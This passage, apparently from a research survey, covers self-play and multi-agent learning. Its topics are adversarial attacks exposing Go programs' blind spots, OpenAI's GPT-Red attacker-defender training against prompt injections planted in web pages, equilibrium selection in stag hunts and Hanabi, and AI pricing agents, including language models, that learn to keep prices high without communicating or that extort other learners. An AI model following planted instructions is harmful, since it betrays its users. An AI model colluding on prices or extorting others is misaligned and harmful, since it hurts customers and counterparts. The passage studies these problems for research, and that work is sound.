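In the arms race, the defender played 18 percent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It soon learned to beat each attacker more than 95 percent of the time, and with a moderate amount of search it usually beat all the earlier ones too. Tests against those attackers alone would have missed a remaining weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that had never played against the intermediate defenders, and it won 81 percent of games against the final defender at 512 visits. Training it took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defender.

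The same attacker won only 4 percent of games when the defender used 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds of training made attacks that take little compute harder. The ninth-round attacker did better against deep search, winning 42 percent of games when the defender used 65,536 visits. A copy of the defender would win 50 percent, so this result doesn't by itself show that the defender is exploitable. It is still a bad sign, because the attacker is otherwise a weak player.

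Most of the successful attacks were variants of the original. The variants look alike to people, who find them about equally easy to defend against. The defender seems to have learned to deal with each variant without learning the general rule. The attackers needed 18 times as much computing power as the defender over the nine rounds, which limited how many variants the defender could practice against.

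Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause. Go programs from several developers share the weakness, and the transformer result shows that convolutional networks aren't to blame. The programs also all train against themselves. An opponent with the same strength and the same way of judging positions may never play the moves that would reveal a shared mistake, so training settles on flawed judgments. This is plausible, but Tseng and colleagues didn't test it, and they acknowledge that the problem could lie in deep learning more generally. A direct test would train a comparable program against a varied population of opponents and then attack it with the same effort.

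They suggest PSRO or the method behind R-NaD as possible remedies. Both did worse than ordinary policy gradients in Rudolph and colleagues' experiments, which is some reason to doubt the suggestion. But those experiments used small boards, where self-play is less likely to miss whole classes of positions, so they don't show how either method would do in Go.

More recently, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat the strong Go program KataGo 2–1 in a July 2026 series, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. KataGo gave Shin a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin won the second game by protecting that lead. The series is therefore better evidence of KataGo's ordinary strength under those conditions than of its blind spots.

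A month later, the champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be very bad at the game (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). Ke described this as finding a bug, not as winning through strength. His claim fits Tseng and colleagues' results, but it is an anecdote, not a controlled test of a particular program.

### Attackers and defenders built from language models

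Researchers now measure the robustness of language models in a similar way, using automated attackers that adapt to the model. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) compares a new adversarial training method, AdvGame, with Self-RedTeam, the method with a theorem that a defender at equilibrium is safe. Two of the three attackers succeeded far less often against the AdvGame model, in 7 and 10 percent of cases compared with 37 and 40 percent for Self-RedTeam. The third succeeded slightly more often against AdvGame, in 25 percent of cases compared with 23. Each figure is only a lower bound on the success rate a better attacker could achieve.

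In July 2026, OpenAI described a much larger effort in *GPT-Red*. An attacker tries to make defenders follow malicious instructions planted in material they read, such as a web page. The attacker earns reward when it succeeds within the rules, and the defenders earn reward for resisting and finishing their original task. The final run used about as much computing power as OpenAI's reinforcement learning for its recent production models.

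In smaller controlled runs where the attacker and defender learned at the same time, the attacker's success rate rose as it discovered a new strategy, fell as the defender learned to resist it, and rose again with the next one. This pattern could mean that the two sides were going in circles, so the researchers also played saved versions against one another. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost every saved defender. The defender's robustness on separate tests also rose fairly steadily, and ended higher than when it trained against attackers that didn't learn. Both sides seem to have made real progress, unlike the rock-paper-scissors networks that beat only their immediate predecessors.

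The choice of opponents made a large difference. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies. An attacker trained against a frozen defender did well against that defender but worse against others. With many defenders, the attacker learned to look for each one's weaknesses. In one run against nine frozen models, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others. This supports Tseng and colleagues' suspicion that training against too few opponents leaves blind spots, although their suspicion was mainly about defenders and this evidence is about attackers.

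OpenAI then used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6. The model resisted from just over 50 percent to 89 percent of the time on attacks, datasets and types of task that it hadn't trained on. Fewer than 4 percent of GPT-Red's attacks on it succeeded in scenarios from a public competition. The model resisted every attack in a set that people had written for that competition.

These are strong results, but none of the paper's listed evaluations trains a new attacker from a different starting point against the finished GPT-5.6, which is the test that the Go defender failed. GPT-Red can adjust its attacks during a test, so it's a harder opponent than a fixed list of prompts. But GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and the Go defender had also learned to beat the attackers it trained with.

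### Opponents who sabotage themselves

In a zero-sum game, an opponent who wants to win behaves the same way as one who wants to hurt you. In other games the two can behave very differently, so it's unclear what a "worst-case opponent" should be. Suppose either of our two drivers can also park across the road, which gives both drivers a reward of −1. An adversary that minimizes the other driver's reward will always do this. Every policy then scores −1 against it, so the test provides nothing to learn from.

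*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage. To prevent it, the paper allows only adversaries whose policy is a best response to at least one policy the other player might use. Parking across the road is never a best response, but keeping right is a best response to a driver who keeps right. An adversary facing a driver who always keeps left will therefore keep right. The driver can learn from this, and does best by choosing each side half the time, which guarantees an average of 0.5 against any allowed opponent. In a zero-sum game the restriction changes nothing, since the policy that hurts the opponent most is already a best response.

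To train such an adversary, Lauffer and colleagues give it a practice partner called a manipulator. They train the adversary only to maximize its reward with this partner, and they train the manipulator so that what the adversary learns will work badly with the policy under test. The manipulator's updates account for how its behavior will affect the adversary's next learning step, much as LOLA learners account for their opponents' updates. After training, they discard the manipulator and keep the adversary.

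One test of this used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A policy trained by self-play earned 240 points with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the adversary. The policy had learned to move clockwise around the kitchen and relied on its partner doing the same. The adversary went counterclockwise, which is just as sensible, and the two got in each other's way. An ordinary adversary would have lowered the score by not cooking, which wouldn't have revealed this flaw.

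In another game, two players who can't see each other earn reward by collecting coins of the same color. The table shows how policies from three training methods did against three kinds of adversary:

| How the policy trained | Reward at the end of training | Against an unrestricted adversary | Against a restricted adversary that minimizes its reward | Against a restricted adversary that maximizes its regret |
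|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a restricted adversary that minimizes its reward | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a restricted adversary that maximizes its regret | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Regret here means how much better another policy does with the same adversary. The unrestricted adversary reduces every policy's reward to zero by collecting no coins. Against the other two adversaries, the self-play policy looks robust in one test and fragile in the other. Outside zero-sum games, a robustness score therefore depends on the adversary's goal as well as its capability.

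The restriction's formal definition still allows an idle adversary. If one cook blocks the plates, the pair earns nothing whatever the other cook does, so every policy, including standing idle, is a best response to the blocker. Lauffer and colleagues' adversaries avoided sabotage in experiments, but this must be partly because of how they were trained, not only because of the definition. The restriction does not help against real saboteurs, such as an attacker who gains from making a system fail. A developer who expects such attackers has to specify what they want and what they can do, as OpenAI did by giving its attacker no reward for attacks that broke the rules.

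### What exploitability implies about goals

Low exploitability limits what a system can be aiming for within a game. If two policies have an exploitability of 0.01, the most each player could gain by switching policies adds up to 0.02 across the two, so neither can be giving up more than that per game. Turning a win into a loss lowers a player's payoff by 2, so a player that deliberately lost a winnable game once in every fifty games would be giving up 0.04 per game. This exceeds the limit, so we can rule out any hidden aim that would make it do this. At 0.14, the approximate figure for phantom tic-tac-toe, the same calculation would allow a player to deliberately lose a winnable game about once in every seven games.

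The calculation can't rule out aims that don't worsen a player's results in the game, such as a rock-paper-scissors player's desire to smash the table. It also can't show whether a program would tamper with the scoreboard, because the game it covers has no such move.

A policy's high exploitability is also weak evidence about its goals. KataGo's search looks for moves it estimates will lead to a win, so in a limited sense it aims to win. It loses to Wang and colleagues' challenger because its estimates are badly wrong for certain shapes. The Go results are therefore evidence against the prediction that self-play produces policies that earn the most reward available against every opponent, but they don't settle whether self-play produces systems that try to earn that reward.

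## Which outcome training reaches when several are stable

Exploitability doesn't help predict which of several equilibria training will reach. Outside two-player zero-sum games, these equilibria can differ in payoff as well as behavior, and the rewards alone don't determine the outcome.

### A stag hunt with numbers

Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare, and earn the following:

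| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

If the partner hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag earns 4q on average and hunting hare earns 3, so stag is the better choice only if q is above 3/4. A policy that trains against its current copy therefore moves toward stag if its initial probability of hunting stag is above 3/4, and toward hare if it is below. If the initial probabilities are evenly spaced, three quarters of them lead to the worse equilibrium, in which both hunt hare.

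Two learners with separate starting points end up hunting stag even less often. Let p₁ and p₂ be their probabilities of hunting stag. Under plain gradient ascent, p₁ changes at the rate 4p₂ − 3 and p₂ at the rate 4p₁ − 3. The gap between them shrinks, but their sum grows only if it starts above 3/2, which is true for one eighth of all pairs of starting points.

In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) prove an upper limit on the chance of reaching the stag outcome from random starting points. For the payoffs above, the limit is a loose 44 percent, but it tightens as hunting stag alone becomes riskier. The chance is below 2 percent if two stag hunters earn 4 each, two hare hunters earn 1 each, and a lone stag hunter loses 100 while the partner hunting hare earns 3. Tang and colleagues also trained networks on similar games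 with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. The networks rarely learned to hunt stag, and did so less often as the possible loss grew.

### Training on the wrong rewards

Their remedy, reward randomization, works as follows:

1. Draw several random sets of rewards for the same game.
2. Train a pair of policies on each set.
3. Score every pair on the original rewards.
4. Take the best pair and continue training it on the original rewards.

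Randomizing the rewards works because an equilibrium that is hard to reach can still be stable. If the random rewards make hunting stag alone harmless, most starting points lead to both policies hunting stag. Once they do, neither gains by switching under the original rewards. Tang and colleagues prove that in any stag hunt, each random draw finds the better equilibrium at least 40 percent of the time, so the chance that ten draws all fail is at most 0.6 percent. In the game with the loss of 100, ten restarts with the original rewards would succeed at most 18 percent of the time.

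They also tried the method on a simplified version of *Agar.io*, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning players hunt small, fast cells that a script controls. Hunting together is more efficient, but the larger player can eat the smaller one. The table shows results for a version with no penalty for losing mass:

| Training method | Reward | Joint hunts per game | Attacks on the other player per game |
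|---|---|---|---|
| Several policies in parallel, original rewards | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Original rewards plus a bonus for exploring | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Best randomized rewards | 6.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| The same, after more training on the original rewards | 8.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The most cooperative players attacked each other most often because they had learned to take turns splitting into small cells and letting the other eat some of them. An evaluator who counted attacks would have ranked these players as the most aggressive.

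In another version, players lost reward along with mass. Under ordinary training, they learned to hunt and sometimes reached a good outcome by cooperating. Then one happened to eat the other, gained a large immediate reward and became aggressive. Eventually, both kept apart and hunted alone.

These results are averages over only three training runs, in games whose rewards depend on a few adjustable numbers. The method also needs someone who controls the training of every player and can decide which outcome counts as best. A developer training a team has that control, but companies whose systems interact in a market don't.

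### Conventions that strangers don't share

In a stag hunt, all the hunters prefer the same equilibrium. When several equilibria are equally good, every training run can reach one of the best, but systems from different runs can still be unable to work together.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a ten-lever game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players each pull a lever without communicating. If they choose the same one, they earn 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth; otherwise they earn nothing. Self-play settles on one of the first nine and earns 1. But policies from two separate runs match only one time in nine, so they average about 0.11 when paired.

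Other-Play, the method Hu and colleagues propose, trains each policy with a partner that has relabeled the game at random. It maximizes

E over φ of [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where J is the shared reward and φ is a random relabeling that leaves the rules unchanged. Relabeling can swap any of the nine equal levers but can't move the tenth, so a policy that pulls the tenth lever always matches its partner and earns 0.9. Ordinary self-play would never choose that lever.

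The next test case was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints from a limited supply. The highest possible score is 25.

| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, plus practice at predicting its own cards | 24.09 | 17.65 |
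| Other-Play, plus the same practice | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In one mismatch, a player hinted at a color to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as a signal to play the second card. Scores with the training partner are nearly identical in all four rows, so one could not predict such mismatches from them.

People also did better with Other-Play. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with its best policy and 9.15 with a strong self-play policy. That self-play policy had scored 20.99 with versions of itself that differed only in their random starting point, so scoring well with such similar partners was evidently not enough for playing well with people.

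Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on known symmetries, such as the interchangeable colors in Hanabi. A policy can still learn to use a hint of any color to mean "play the fifth card." *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play policies scored 23.98 when playing with themselves but 17.36 when playing with policies from separate training runs. The method introduced in that paper starts from a policy that uses no conventions, and the gap between its two scores is much smaller.

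The problem also occurs without neural networks. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) ran counterfactual regret minimization 30 times on a tiny version of Hanabi. Different runs learned different conventions, and their policies miscoordinated when paired. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) studies the question in language models, using games with two equally good conventions and a safe option that requires neither convention.

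### Why repeated games have more equilibria

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's best response is to defect. Repeating the game adds equilibria in which players cooperate because each would punish the other for defecting.

Suppose two firms each set a high or a low price every round. They earn 3 each if both prices are high and 1 each if both are low. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 4 and leaves the rival with 0. In a single round, the low price is better whatever the rival does. Suppose both firms follow a rule called Pavlov, or "win-stay, lose-shift". Each charges the high price if their last prices matched and the low price if they didn't. A firm that undercuts gains 1 in that round but loses 2 in the next, when both prices are low, and then both return to the high price. With discount factor γ, undercutting is profitable only if 1 > 2γ, so when γ is above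 1/2, following Pavlov is an equilibrium. Always charging the low price is also an equilibrium.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple learners often end up at high prices. They simulated two firms that each used Q-learning to choose among 15 prices and could remember the previous round. Nobody told the firms to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate. On a scale where 0 percent is the profit at the one-round equilibrium and 100 percent is monopoly profit, the firms averaged between 70 and 90 percent, depending on how fast they learned and how long they explored. With typical settings, two firms reached 85 percent, three reached 64 percent and four reached 56 percent.

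Calvano and colleagues then forced one firm to undercut the other. The rival cut its price too, and prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the undercutting firm lost money overall. When the firms put little weight on future profit, the profit gain fell as low as 16 percent, as we would expect if the threat of retaliation had been keeping prices up.

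### First guesses decide the outcome

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a paper published in its final form in 2025, prove that Q-learning can move from constant defection to Pavlov. Their proof covers two players who share one table of estimates. In the pricing example with γ = 0.6, suppose the firms never experiment and start with these estimates of long-run profit:

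| Last round | Estimate for a low price | Estimate for a high price |
|---|---|---|
| Both prices low | 3.5 | 3 |
| Both prices high | 6 | 5 |

After mismatched prices, the firms also rate the low price higher, so they begin by always charging it. If the learning steps are small, this happens:

1. Both charge the low price every round, and the 3.5 falls toward its true value of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. Once it drops below 3, they switch to the high price after a round of low prices.
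2. After a round of high prices they still prefer the low price, so they alternate. The 6 falls toward about 4.4, the value of alternating. Once it drops below 5, they keep the high price.
3. Both now charge the high price every round, and the 5 rises toward 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5. Nothing gives them a reason to change again.

If the 3 had been a 2, the firms would have stayed at step 1 and charged the low price forever. If the 5 had been a 4, they would have stayed at step 2 and kept alternating. The game and the learning rule are the same in all three cases, so an arbitrary first guess determines whether each firm ends up earning 1, 2 or 3 per round.

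Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to learners that occasionally act at random. In their experiments, too much randomness prevented cooperation, and no run produced cooperation at a rate of 20 percent. Neural networks that first practiced against a random opponent and then trained by self-play also learned Pavlov. The main limitation is that the learners share a table. However, Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which separate learners switched among several strategies but mostly played Pavlov.

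### Strategy or artifact

Economists disagree about whether such results show collusion. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call high prices "genuine" collusion if the threat of punishment keeps them high, and "spurious" if the firms have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. They tested firms with no memory, which can't punish a rival for undercutting. Firms that explored at random learned to charge almost the lowest profitable price. Firms that explored only because they started with very optimistic estimates settled on much higher prices, even though undercutting would have been profitable.

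Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that the spurious kind can arise from chance alone. If every firm happens to charge the same high price throughout its exploration, no firm learns what undercutting would earn, and all of them keep that price. The same can happen at the competitive price, so the outcome depends on which prices the firms happen to try while exploring. The theorem guarantees only that the probability of such a path is positive. With two firms, 15 prices and no initial preference among them, the chance that both firms choose the required price in the first round is 1 in 225.

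Critics think the original result is largely spurious too. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) studied the same algorithm with only two prices and found that many of the high prices didn't come from collusive equilibria. It also showed that strategies without any punishment scheme can produce the same dip and recovery after a forced price cut. For example, a firm might react almost arbitrarily to a pair of prices it has rarely seen, and if its usual price is near the top of the range, almost any reaction will look like retaliation. Lambin, an economist at ESSEC Business School, likewise attributes the high prices to simultaneous learning and considers the apparent punishments spurious.

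The 2020 study has a partial answer, because it also calculated each firm's best response to the other's final strategy. In about half of the sessions with typical settings, both firms were already playing best responses, and on average the firms gave up only 0.2 percent of the available payoff. This makes it unlikely that the firms had simply overlooked a profitable price cut. However, these results describe the firms only after training, which took an average of 850,000 rounds at mid-range settings, or more than a year and a half at one price change per minute. Den Boer and colleagues argue that a firm should judge an algorithm by its total profit, including profit during learning, and by that standard a reasonable alternative can do much better than Q-learning.

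Both sides accept that the outcome depends on how the firms explore. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites results in which Q-learners showed no collusion once they explored at random often enough. High prices can also arise without reinforcement learning. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) considers firms that estimate demand from past sales while ignoring their rivals' prices. It proves that if the firms first experiment with sufficiently similar prices, they all end up charging more than the competitive price, without communicating or punishing each other.

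As evidence from real markets, Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of German gas stations in which pricing software raised margins only where several competitors used it. That pattern fits both explanations. The difference between them matters most when a new competitor arrives, because firms that know how to punish undercutting can respond to it, while firms that never learned about it may lose their customers.

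### Pricing by language models

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, because they already have general knowledge and follow written instructions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) gives this as the reason to test them separately from Q-learners, whose collusion might never matter in practice because they train slowly and competitors may be able to exploit them. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in simulated markets with two and three firms. At least one model kept prices above the one-round equilibrium in both market sizes.

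Other experiments vary the instructions or the opponents. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) has copies of GPT-4o set prices for 300 rounds under two prompts, one meant to encourage collusion and the other competition. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) studies whether DeepSeek-R1 agents still collude when they differ from one another. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), models from different providers run four competing firms. Mixed markets like these resemble pairing Hanabi players from separate runs, and they are more realistic than markets of identical copies.

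These models did most of their learning before entering the market, so the experiments are weak evidence about what training *in* a market would select. But a model trained on text about price wars and cartels doesn't start from a random policy, and the experiments do show that a starting policy can already favor one outcome.

### Learners that influence other learners

LOLA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a form of opponent shaping, in which a learner takes account of how its own behavior will change what the others learn. In the stag hunt, it changes the first hunter's probability of hunting stag at the rate

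(4p₂ − 3) + η × 4p₁ × 4

The first part is the ordinary incentive. In the second, η is the size of the partner's next learning step, 4p₁ is how much the first hunter gains as the partner hunts stag more often, and the final 4 is how strongly the first hunter's choices push the partner's next step toward stag.

If both hunters use LOLA and hunt stag with the same probability p, the rate is 4p − 3 + 16ηp. With η = 0.1, it is positive whenever p is above about 0.54, so 46 percent of evenly spaced starting points lead to stag, up from 25 percent. This fits Bouteiller and colleagues' simulations, in which ordinary learners settled on hare and LOLA learners on stag. But the 16ηp term is zero when p is zero, so two hunters who always hunt hare continue to do so.

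Shaping doesn't have to benefit both sides. At the one-lane bridge, a driver who always goes while the other is still learning teaches the other to wait, and then earns 2 on every trip. In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues described a method that learns across an opponent's entire training, and found that it could learn to extort ordinary learners in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. A learner using this method solves something close to the enlarged decision process discussed earlier, so the single-learner view applies fairly well to it as long as the opponent's learning rule stays fixed.

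### What a prediction has to specify

Besides the rewards, a forecaster needs to know the starting policy, the algorithm, the amount of exploration and the opponents. In the stag hunt, changing these alone can move the result from one extreme to the other:

| Training setup | Evenly spaced starting points that lead to stag |
|---|---|
| One policy trains against its current copy | 25% |
| The same, but it acts at random a fifth of the time | 19% |
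| The same, but it uses LOLA with η = 0.1 and doesn't act at random | 46% |
| Two ordinary learners start separately | 12.5% |
| The partner always hunts hare | 0% |
| The partner always hunts stag | 100% |

Exploration lowers the figure in the second row because a policy that would otherwise hunt stag with probability p does so with probability 0.8p + 0.1. That exceeds 3/4 only if p is above about 0.81.

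The percentages also depend on starting points being evenly spaced. A model that already hunts stag 90 percent of the time will reach the better outcome with a copy of itself in the first three setups. For systems built on language models, the starting policy may therefore matter more than anything else in the table, and developers can measure it before training.

### Will the trained system compete for resources?

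One of the three conditions for predicting from equilibria was that every equilibrium that training might reach has the predicted property. Harris and simonsdsuo avoided the question of which equilibrium training reaches by holding the human's policy fixed in their grid experiments. If that policy isn't fixed, the prediction that the trained system will compete for resources may be true at some stable outcomes and false at others.

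In *Agar.io*, the claim is false when the players hunt together or take turns being eaten, both of which earn more reward than hunting alone. A narrower claim, that each player will try to gain mass, fits most outcomes but not all, because under some randomized rewards the smaller player learned to wait in a corner for the larger one to eat it.

Pricing shows that an absence of competition can be harmful, because customers pay more when firms don't compete. If both firms always charge the low price, they compete for customers and together earn 2 per round. If both always charge the high price, neither tries to take the other's customers, and together they earn 6. A forecaster who predicts that the firms will undercut each other is wrong in the second case, while one who predicts that they will profit at their customers' expense is right in both.
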